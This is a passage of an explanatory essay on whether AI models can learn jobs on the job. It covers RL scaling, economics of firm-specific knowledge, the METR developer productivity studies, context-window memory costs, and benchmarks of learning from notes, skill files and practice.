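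A second, weaker pattern in the data points slightly towards the contingent world. Some models were good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five that fitted this pattern best were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, and it comes from models released up to 2025, so newer ones may differ.

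The wide range of model ages also inflates the correlations. Some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Comparisons among models from a single year would be more informative, but there are fewer of them. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, other researchers have found one or three underlying factors where Epoch AI found two, mainly because they sampled different models and benchmarks.

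### How much improvement more RL buys

If reinforcement learning (RL) needed little compute, a laboratory could train a model on every field separately, and transfer would matter less. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) uses charts that OpenAI published about its reasoning models to estimate how much compute RL needs.

He started with o1, the first of them. On a mathematics contest, letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent. Giving it 100 times as much RL raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in computing for the same gain, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times as much. A similar chart for o3, which OpenAI released later, fitted this rule.

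Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training computing than the one before. Other researchers had estimated that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more thinking, which is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does for the same gain, so matching the step would take about 1,000,000 times more RL.

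Early increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. If RL compute rises from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 10 per cent, the total rises by about 9 per cent. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 already used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

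Ord's estimate relies on a few charts, some with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and mostly on results from one kind of mathematics contest. It also assumes that training methods stay the same, but Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient. Models kept improving quickly in 2026, so it would be a mistake to treat Ord's figures as a ceiling.

Measurements are improving slowly. In the same month, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reported a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and noted that RL lacked the predictive methods researchers have for pre-training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel accused optimists of "laundering the prestige of pretraining scaling", since RL had no well-fitted public trend of its own. The straight line that Amodei described two months later has the same shape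 as Ord's curve. Amodei and Ord disagree about whether laboratories can keep paying for tenfold increases, and Amodei didn't say how steep Anthropic's line is.

A curve of this shape also gives laboratories a reason to spread their training widely, even if nothing carries over. If each field starts at 20 per cent and follows Ord's rule, reaching 50 per cent takes 100 times as much RL, and reaching 80 per cent takes 10,000 times as much. With the RL needed to take one field to 80 per cent, a laboratory could take 100 fields to 50 per cent. Models trained this way would look general on a wide set of benchmarks but still fall short of what an employer needs in each job.

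### Telling general ability from wide coverage

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and absent from models' training, then checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. It notes that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what a laboratory trained its model on, and so don't know what is unusual for that model. It adds that benchmarks tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which makes transfer look worse than it is.

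A laboratory knows what it trained on, so it could run a better experiment. It could withhold every environment for one occupation, such as reviewing contracts, and train separate copies of the same base model on environments for 10, 100 and 1,000 other occupations, with the same amount of practice for each occupation. It would then have each copy review contracts and count how many tasks it needed to practise before it reached a professional standard.

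If training on more tasks produces general ability, the first score should rise with each copy and the number of practice tasks should fall. If broader training only teaches the tasks it includes, neither should change much until a similar occupation is added. The result would depend on what the laboratory counted as similar. For example, a copy trained on legal research would have an advantage with contracts that had nothing to do with general ability, so the experiment would also have to withhold related legal work. It would need to withhold several occupations, some whose work is easy to check and some whose work is hard to check, because Amodei's remaining doubt concerns work that is hard to check.

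Wide coverage could still be enough to sell a very capable model. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit in principle to training on everything, but if each skill has to be trained separately, a developer has to pay for each improvement, and progress depends on revenue continuing to grow. Ng also expects piecemeal work, helped by the limited transfer that models show, to keep progress rapid. Contract review has many buyers, so a laboratory would pay to train for it whether or not skills transfer. A job that only a few hundred people do might never get its own training environments, and there a model with general ability would clearly do better from the start than one with only wide coverage.

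## How much of a job can be learned only inside the organisation?

A model with every skill that a lawyer could take to her next employer would still have no information about the organisation using it. How much that matters depends on how much of the job is specific to the organisation, which economists were trying to measure in human workers long before language models existed.

### Hayek, Polanyi and Becker

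Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He thought planners could gather scientific knowledge, but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers. The shipper could easily tell somebody which ship has space on Tuesday, but thousands of people hold knowledge like this, and it is out of date by Wednesday. Knowledge of what the finance director will accept this quarter is of the same kind.

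The philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different obstacle in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote, and his example was that we can recognise a face among a thousand others without being able to say how. Software can still learn a tacit skill from examples, without anyone having to explain it, and has learned to recognise faces this way. But face recognition took a great many examples, and one company may have very few of whatever it wants a model to learn.

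In a 1962 article and in *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker asked who pays for training. General training makes a worker more productive at other firms too, so an employer that paid for it could lose her to a rival offering her full value. Workers therefore tend to pay for it themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learn. Specific training raises her productivity only at the firm that provides it. If she is worth V to other employers and V + S to her own, any wage between V and V + S leaves both her and the firm better off than if she left. Becker's theory implies that they will share the cost and benefit of specific training, and that pay should rise with time spent at one firm. A newcomer, whether a person or an AI model, lacks the specific training that produces S.

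### Surgeons with two hospitals

Heart surgeons in Pennsylvania often work at more than one hospital in the same period. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, could therefore compare the same surgeon in different organisations without having to allow for years of extra experience. They had records of every coronary bypass operation in the state in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In a typical quarter, about 30 per cent of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital.

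They then estimated how a patient's risk of dying in hospital depended on the surgeon's recent practice. In simplified form,

log-odds of death = a + b × (surgeon's recent cases at this hospital) + c × (surgeon's recent cases elsewhere) + adjustments

where the adjustments allow for how ill the patient was and for the past records of the surgeon and the hospital. If practice carried over completely from one hospital to another, b and c would be equal. In fact, an increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's cases at a hospital went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death there, against a typical risk of 1.8 per cent. A similar increase in cases elsewhere went with a fall of 0.01 points, which could easily be chance.

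The effect on a surgeon's overall results was smaller than this suggests. Huckman and Pisano estimated that a surgeon with an average record, who split operations 60 to 40 between two hospitals, would lower patients' death rate from 3.00 to 2.68 per cent by doing them all at the main one. If every such surgeon in Pennsylvania did this, it would prevent about 12 of 598 deaths a year. A surgeon's past record strongly predicted results wherever he or she operated, so most of the skill carried over between hospitals.

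The part of a surgeon's performance that didn't carry over between hospitals may have depended on the staff rather than on the surgeon's own knowledge. Anaesthetists and nurses usually work for one hospital, and a practised team can operate with very little talk. A surgeon who brings in many patients may also get the best staff. When Huckman and Pisano allowed for each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations, the gap between b and c was similar but no longer statistically significant. They also couldn't tell whether surgeons and teams had learned to work together or had suited each other from the start.

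### Analysts who changed banks

Star stock analysts who changed banks did about 20 per cent worse on average and had not recovered five years later, although analysts who move follow the same industry and mostly serve the same clients. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) tracked 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. It counted as a star anyone in the annual rankings of the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which asks money managers to score analysts on things such as earnings estimates and industry knowledge. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street for the study, 85 per cent thought that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

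*Can They Take It With Them?* (*Management Science*, 2008) reports large differences around the average. The decline was greatest among analysts who moved to a weaker bank or moved alone. Among those who moved between equally strong banks, performance declined for only two years. Those who went to a stronger bank, or took colleagues with them, suffered no significant decline.

The two-year dip among analysts who moved between equally strong banks is probably the best measure of what a newcomer has to learn, because their resources didn't change much. The longer decline among those who moved to weaker banks is partly due to lost support. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days trying to get information that an assistant there would have found in under an hour. The rankings are also based on client votes, so an analyst at a bank with a smaller sales force may have received fewer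 votes without doing worse analysis. A model would avoid some of these losses because it keeps its existing support when it takes on a new customer, but it would still have to learn what took the analysts two years.

### Pay and length of service

Becker's theory suggests looking at wages, but people with long service earn more partly because they have more general experience and because workers tend to stay in jobs that paid well from the start. Robert Topel, in "Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages" (1991), estimated that ten years with one employer raised the pay of a typical American man by more than 25 per cent beyond what experience alone would bring. Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko had found a much smaller effect in 1987. Altonji and Nicolas Williams reassessed both sets of results in 2005 and estimated the effect at about 11 per cent.

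These figures are only a rough guide to S. Wages understate S if employers keep part of the benefit, as Becker expected, and overstate it if employers raise pay with seniority to keep people loyal.

The studies of surgeons, analysts and wages measure different things, so their results can't properly be averaged. But in each, between a tenth and a quarter of what experienced people are worth stays with the organisation. Most of their worth seems to be portable, which is good news for anyone training a general model.

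Even so, a model without company knowledge could be worth less than four-fifths of an employee. The lawyer who offers two years' fees when one would do has made an expensive mistake, however good her drafting is. If nobody can tell in advance which drafts contain such mistakes, a colleague has to check all of them. Being ready for work includes working without that supervision, which a small gap in knowledge can prevent.

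### A video editor's six months

In their February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei when an AI would have the ability that one of Patel's video editors has six months into the job. Over many months, the editors learn what Patel's audience likes, what he likes and how to make trade-offs.

Amodei answered that a model with full control of a computer could study Patel's earlier interviews, read what people said about them on Twitter, look through the edit history, question Patel and his staff, and use all this to do the job. He thought the main obstacle was operating the computer reliably. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 per cent to 65 or 70 per cent in 15 months.

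Patel replied that computer use wasn't what stopped him. He had spent years building tools for tasks that only involved reading and writing text, such as finding the best clips in a transcript. The models' work was perhaps a seven out of ten, and he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee.

Amodei's answer is fairly strong for this job. Patel may not be able to put his taste into words, but several years of his edits are examples of it, and he is there to answer questions. The edits show what he cut but not why, so a model could still draw the wrong lesson from them. It's also unclear what the missing three points out of ten are. Better training would supply them, and make the six months matter less, if they are general editorial judgement, but not if they are Patel's own preferences.

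### The codebase as a written record

Amodei's best evidence came from programming. He said that unfamiliarity with a company's code is not among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code, and that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves. He thinks the model gets what it needs by reading the company's existing code.

Patel suggested that programming is special because the codebase acts as an external memory, and he wondered how many other jobs have one. The two men hardly disagree about programming. A codebase contains the finished product and usually the tests it must pass. It usually also has a dated history of changes with notes on what each was for, but the contracts department's archive has no such notes.

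Patel then brought up an experiment at METR, described by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks, mostly of two hours or less, and AI was randomly allowed or disallowed for each one. Over 246 tasks, they took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

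METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including undocumented knowledge. One developer said the model had no information about the data that would pass through the code, and so had no basis for keeping an odd line needed for compatibility with older versions. Others said it put changes in the wrong place, as a new contributor would. The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from what developers told METR, and simpler explanations, such as unreliable output, are also possible. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions.

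Developers also lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. This could mean that the model lacked their knowledge, or that they were already too quick for any assistant to help much. AI did help with unfamiliar tasks. One developer estimated that it had saved him three hours on a feature new to him, and another learned from Cursor about a testing function in his own project that he hadn't known existed. The second case illustrates Amodei's argument, since the knowledge was in the code and the model found it faster than a person with years on the project.

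### Later measurements

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported results for ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
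| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR calls the new data unreliable. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours alone but that AI could finish in two. These choices probably exclude the largest time savings from the data, so METR thinks the true benefit is likely to be greater than its estimates. A participant in the 2025 trial also wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

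Even so, the direction of the change favours Amodei. The returning developers knew their projects at least as well as before, and the models still lacked five years' experience of them, yet AI apparently went from slowing the developers down to saving them time. Better models and tools seem to have made up for much of the missing familiarity. The new developers' results also support this view. Their projects included smaller and younger ones, which should have less unwritten history, so if missing history were the main obstacle, AI should have helped these developers more. It seems to have helped them less, though the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure.

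When Patel raised the first trial, Amodei said that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous and that a company under such commercial pressure had no time to fool itself. The developers in the trial had been just as sure that AI made them faster, but METR's timings showed that they were slower with it. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Looking back, they thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was timing the developers in the trial. METR's own staff, who knew the trial's result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

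Anthropic's case now has better support than its chief executive's word. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers used internal data to study how fast the company was improving its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they found the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and tentatively credited AI help with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Models evidently do valuable work at Anthropic alongside people who know the company well. Anthropic also decides what its models practise on, so they may be unusually well suited to its own work.

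METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which local knowledge hardly mattered. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Newer models speed up work that a capable outsider could do. We would learn much more about company knowledge from a similar experiment on work that only a long-serving employee could do.

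In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools with others that adopted them at different times. Coding became more productive, but output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review code changes, sent a larger share of them back and made more comments. Reviewers often know why an odd line of code has to stay, so part of the extra review may come from applying company knowledge. But reviewers also catch ordinary bugs, and the paper's abstract doesn't separate the two.

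### Slow firms or unready models

One proposed reason why companies haven't given capable models more of their work is that the models lack context. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a much-quoted report from MIT's NANDA project, claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, mainly because the tools don't retain feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. The report drew on interviews with 52 organisations, answers from 153 senior managers and a review of some 300 public projects. NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, so it has an interest in this explanation being accepted. The 95 per cent figure deserves little weight, because projects fail to make a return for many reasons. The complaint about feedback is more useful, since it matches what Patel found with his transcripts.

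Amodei's explanation is that large companies change slowly. Even when a model could remove an obstacle itself, for example by rewriting an old program that checks code before release, a person has to tell it to. He doesn't claim that the models are already good enough for everything, and he told Patel that AGI had not arrived. He says the models' abilities are growing fast and that companies' use of them is also growing fast, with a slight lag. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, which fits his description of fast adoption.

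Patel calls this explanation "cope". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join a new economy immediately, and argues that a true AGI would do the same. Patel adds that companies would gladly spend trillions of dollars a year on such AI workers.

The word "entrepreneurial" makes the comparison stronger than it first appears, because an immigrant whom no large company will hire can open a business. An AI that could do the same wouldn't have to go through a company's procurement department. But "at once" overstates how quickly most people adapt to a new job. Star analysts took two years to recover from moving between similar banks in the same city, and Patel himself thinks a good hire takes about six months to become useful. Companies hire newcomers anyway because they expect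 them to learn, and because they have long experience of employing people. They know how to check references, whom to blame for a mistake and which files a new lawyer may open. They are still working this out for AI agents, so even an AI that learned perfectly would face some delay.

Bureaucracy explains some of the delay in large companies, but once a company has approved a model for every task, it can't explain why staff use the model for some jobs and not others. The reason must lie in the jobs or the model. Developers took to AI so quickly that METR struggled to find people who would work without it, and one of them compared going back to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Patel, whose business has no bureaucracy, found AI disappointing for work on transcripts. One possible explanation for the difference is that some jobs depend more on knowledge found only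 inside the company. Another is that laboratories have trained their models far more heavily on code.

### What the contracts lawyer could write down

The contracts lawyer had four kinds of knowledge, and a company could write some of it down for a model. Nobody has measured how contracts lawyers' knowledge divides among these kinds, so any figure is a guess.

| Kind of knowledge | Share that writing could carry | Where the rest would have to come from |
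|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Nearly all, and the model already has most of it | Recent changes in the law |
| Professional skill | Perhaps a quarter, as checklists and annotated drafts | Practice before release |
| Written firm-specific knowledge | All of it, if somebody can find the files | Nothing |
| Tacit firm-specific knowledge | Perhaps half | Examples, experience and working relationships |

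The last row matters most, and the half is easier to write down than the word "tacit" suggests. The finance director's real limit can be stated in one sentence, and so can the other lawyer's habit with the audit clause. These facts, like the explanation for the developers' odd line of code, are unwritten only because nobody has had a reason to write them down. If the lawyer spent an hour a week noting each departure from the playbook and the reason for it, six months of notes would take her about 26 hours.

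Companies rarely do this for new employees, who arrive only every few years and pick most of it up by listening. A model would consult the notes for every draft, so the company would recoup the same 26 hours much sooner.

Other parts of her knowledge are closer to what Polanyi meant. She can sense when a negotiation is about to collapse, but couldn't say how. A model might learn this from the emails of enough failed deals, but one department may have only a few dozen such deals. She also has standing in the organisation, which isn't knowledge and which no document could give a newcomer. The finance director takes her calls because she has been right before. The analysts who moved with their colleagues, and lost nothing, had probably kept something similar.

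The lawyer and the company also have reasons not to write things down. By Becker's reasoning, the lawyer earns more than a newcomer partly because she knows what a newcomer doesn't, so sharing it would weaken her bargaining position. The company may not want a searchable note explaining when its finance director gives in, because an opposing lawyer might one day obtain it in a lawsuit. Notes also go out of date, because much of this knowledge, like that of Hayek's shipper, is about temporary circumstances. When a new finance director arrives, many of the notes become wrong, and the people handling deals at the time will be the first to discover the errors.

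## Can the context window, notes and retrieval stand in for on-the-job learning?

Six months of the lawyer's notes are useful only if a model can find the relevant note when it needs it and apply it. Developers have several ways to give a model new information without changing its weights. All of them put text into the context window, but they get the text from different places.

The simplest approach is to put everything in the context window. A million-token window can hold the playbook and about forty old contracts of forty pages each. The model compares each token it writes with everything before it, so any clause can influence the draft, but the model may still miss one that matters.

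Retrieval software cuts a company's files into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same with the lawyer's request, then puts the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's into the window. This works with an archive of any size, but it fails when the passage that matters doesn't resemble the request. A search for liability caps would find the playbook's cap of two years' fees. It could easily miss an email in which the finance director wrote "one is fine, nobody else can do this", because the email mentions neither liability nor caps. Many agents now run a keyword search, read the results and search again, which helps if something in the first results points towards the email.

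A model can also write notes for its own later use. When a long session has nearly filled the context window, the program running the agent has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a step developers call compaction. Memory features store short facts from one session for the model to read at the start of the next. In both cases the model has to predict which details will matter later.

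A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, such as reviewing a supplier's contract, often with templates and small programs. A person or a model can write it. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full file only when a task seems to match. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million of these files in public and partner collections. The main instructions in the files they could download had a median length of about 1,200 tokens. A skill file has no effect if the agent never opens it, and it makes the work worse if its method doesn't suit the case.

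### The case for longer windows

Amodei estimates that a million tokens is only days or weeks of human reading, so six months of experience would need a bigger window. Patel pointed out to him that windows grew from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed at roughly that size for about two years. When Patel asked about windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens, Amodei said that nothing fundamental prevented them. A laboratory has to train the model on longer contexts and find enough memory to serve them, and he called both engineering problems.

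Other optimists have estimated how large the context window would need to be. At 30,000 tokens a day, or roughly 22,000 words, a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 working days, about two years in a job. That should be plenty for a new worker to become competent, provided the work is mostly text. The model wouldn't need perfect recall, since a person who read a manual a year ago may have forgotten the wording but kept the skill. Sceptics answer that models use only part of their advertised window well.

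The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gets by with a smaller window. After each task, the model writes detailed documentation, which it stores on disk and looks up when needed, and a few short memories, which stay in the window permanently. If the window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of it, and the model does ten tasks a day with 1,000 tokens of new memories each, the space lasts

(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

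By then, the essay argues, the lab will have released a better model, which will inherit the memories, compress them and carry on. If the model added only 1,000 tokens of memories a day, the same space would last 500 days. The essay distinguishes information about a job, which notes can hold, from general intelligence, which would improve only with new releases.

The arithmetic works only if the notes are good, and according to the essay, today's often aren't. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what information a fresh copy of itself would lack. It also has to ignore notes that don't apply, and the essay describes one model, Kimi K2.5, that kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples. The essay proposes RL on the notes. A model would finish a task and write notes, which fresh copies would then use on similar and unrelated tasks. The score would combine the results of all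 the tasks, minus a penalty for long notes. This is only a sketch, but it would fit easily into laboratories' existing training.

### How much memory six months takes

The memory that Amodei mentioned grows with every token. For each token in the window, the model computes two lists of numbers at each of its layers. The "key" lets the model judge whether that token is relevant to a later one, and the "value" holds the information that the later token takes from it. The model stores both lists, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. In Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta with 70 billion weights, one token takes

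2 lists × 80 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 320 kilobytes

Six months of work is about 125 days. At 30,000 tokens a day, that makes 3.75 million tokens, which take up about 1.2 terabytes at 320 kilobytes each.

| What Llama 3 70B would hold | Tokens | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One forty-page contract | 20,000 | 6.4 gigabytes |
| A million-token window | 1 million | 320 gigabytes |
| Six months of work | 3.75 million | 1.2 terabytes |
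| 500 days of work | 15 million | 4.8 terabytes |
| The model's weights | Trained on 15 trillion | 140 gigabytes |

Keeping six months of one job in context would therefore take more than eight times as much memory as what the model learned in pre-training. In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calculates that the weights store only about 0.075 bits for each token of training text, about 35 million times less than the context stores for each token. Training discards nearly all the details of a particular sentence and keeps what it has in common with others.

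Patel concludes that an AI can't learn jobs by letting this store grow forever. He argues that people compress what they learn, and that this helps them generalise. He mentions people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors.

The practical problem is smaller than it looks from the ratio. As plain text, the six months would fill only about 15 megabytes, so a company could store them for almost nothing and have a model process them only when needed. A rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, enough for eleven of these six-month caches. A laboratory couldn't keep caches in fast memory for every customer at once, but it might for a large legal department during working hours.

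Newer designs also need less memory. DeepSeek's V3 stores a compressed record of 576 numbers per token at each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token, although it has nearly ten times as many weights as Llama 3 70B. At that rate, six months would take about 260 gigabytes. Sparse attention, in which the model consults only a selection of earlier tokens, mainly reduces computation, while cache compaction reduces the memory needed but may lose something important. Patel names both techniques, and he doesn't think network design is the main obstacle to continual learning.

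### Learning rules from a supplied text

A model with enough memory may still fail to use what it stores. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from a text whose contents are new to them. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone service, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The contexts average only 10,400 tokens, a small part of a modern context window. A grading model checks each answer against an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and the answer counts only if it meets all of them.

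Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, so a good score depends on learning from the text. With the context, ten leading models averaged 17.2 per cent in February 2026, and the best, GPT-5.1, scored 23.7 per cent. In June, LLM Stats listed a newer model, MiniMax M3, at 20.5 per cent. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do much better.

The strict scoring explains part of these low figures. If a model met each requirement independently with probability p, it would solve a typical task, which has 16.6 requirements, with probability p^16.6. A solving rate of 23.7 per cent then means that p is about 0.92. Mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share of requirements met is probably lower. Even so, the typical answer may follow most of its instructions and break one or two, and a colleague would have to reread the whole draft.

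The models did better at applying rules than at using judgement. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that required finding and applying the provisions of a legal text, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. The models did much worse at legal advice, where they had to weigh evidence and decide which principles mattered. A playbook should therefore be easier for a model to use than a file of past disputes.

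Most failures involved information the model had been given. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55 per cent ignored something in the context and 62 per cent misapplied something, with many doing both. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements. It also tested twelve methods for helping models learn from a context, which gave only limited gains over supplying the whole text.

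Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate was more than 20 points lower on inputs of over 120,000 tokens than on those of under 15,000, although the longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways. Performance on long inputs may be improving. The programmer Simon Willison thought that OpenAI might have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts, but he wrote this before he had access to GPT-6 Astra.

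Company records are also less tidy than a manual written by an expert. Dou's group at Tencent and Fudan University has since made a companion test from chats, fragmentary notes and records of people's activities, which Epoch AI describes as socially grounded and spread over time. This material is closer to the records a model would have to search to learn what the finance director accepts.

### Instructions from people and from models

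Skill files are meant to supply a method as well as facts. Li and colleagues tested agents on 87 tasks, with and without skill files that people had written. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. The files explained how to handle a type of problem but didn't contain the answer. A program checked the results, and across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved.

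The gain from skill files was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in office work (12.6) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues think the files help most where pre-training covered the procedures poorly. Compact files added 19.0 points and standard-length files 21.5, while exhaustive documentation added only 0.7. On this evidence, a contracts department should write a page or two on handling audit clauses before it writes a manual. Li and colleagues didn't compare the files with irrelevant text of equal length, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the procedures themselves.

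On three of the combinations, they also had the model write its own skill files before it attempted the task.

| Agent and model | Change with files by people, in points | Change with files by the model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The models did worse with their own files than with none. Sometimes the agent never found the file, sometimes writing it took effort away from the task, and sometimes the file stated errors as fact. In the benchmark's first version, summarised in *SoK* (2026), models' own files lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. The two results aren't comparable because, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains, the set of tasks changed between versions, but neither showed a benefit.

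This is weaker evidence against learning on the job than it looks, because the models wrote the files before they had done the work and could include only what they already knew. A lawyer would have the same problem if she wrote a guide to the finance director on her first morning in the job.

Human-written files can also help less when an agent has to choose among many. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of these tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The agent first had to load the right files, then could decide whether to load them, and finally had to pick them out from similar but unhelpful ones taken from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially at each step, although the right files were always available. A large company with thousands of skill files would have the same problem.

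### Patel's saxophone students

Patel thinks that notes can't replace practice. He asks readers to imagine a saxophone student who tries the instrument for the first time, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has never played either. Each student is still a beginner, however good the notes become.

Patel's saxophone comparison suits some jobs better than others. A saxophonist must train lips, breath and fingers, but a model already has much of its professional skill when it is released. A model reading a company's notes is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and reads how the leader likes the solos. Human-written skill files show that notes of this kind work. Patel's argument is strong where the model lacks the underlying skill, or where workers could never explain what they do.

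Epoch AI tried something close to Patel's chain of students in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Agents played the same section of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times and could take notes. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement with practice. They tried few of the possible starting decks and kept making the same tactical mistakes. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

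The results had changed by October. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning by comparing two groups of runs:

learning = best of the last two games in a run of ten − best score in a run of only two

Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives this way in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra now has a higher total score than the typical person in a group that played under similar conditions. It first got there partly by exploiting one very powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned. The models' weights were the same in every game, so these gains must have come from the notes and summaries the models carried forward. This is evidence against the saxophone argument, at least for a game that consists mostly of text and decisions.

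Models still keep poor notes by human standards. Outside auditors found that agents left contradictions in place and filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. Playing 18 games instead of 10 had little further effect. Better models may keep better notes, however. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers a different set of unfamiliar games, describes how Astra tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own dense shorthand.

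In the same board game, Epoch AI compared agents that summarised their work at 250,000 tokens with agents that waited until the window was about 90 per cent full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier summaries, and Claude Opus 5 scored 4.3 points higher. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower and was the only model that clearly benefited from the longer record. For most of these models, a shorter summary was at least as useful as the full history, which weakens the case for trying to fit two years of work into one window.

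### Experience at simulated jobs

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six series of tasks in which each task contains clues that help with later ones. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar company database. It has to discover for itself that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. If it remembers this, it needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

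They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

A gain of 100 per cent would mean that experience had supplied everything the system lacked. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the current leaderboard, includes these results:

| Model | What it kept from earlier tasks | Gain | Cost of a run |
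|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The full history | 24.1% | $30.43 |
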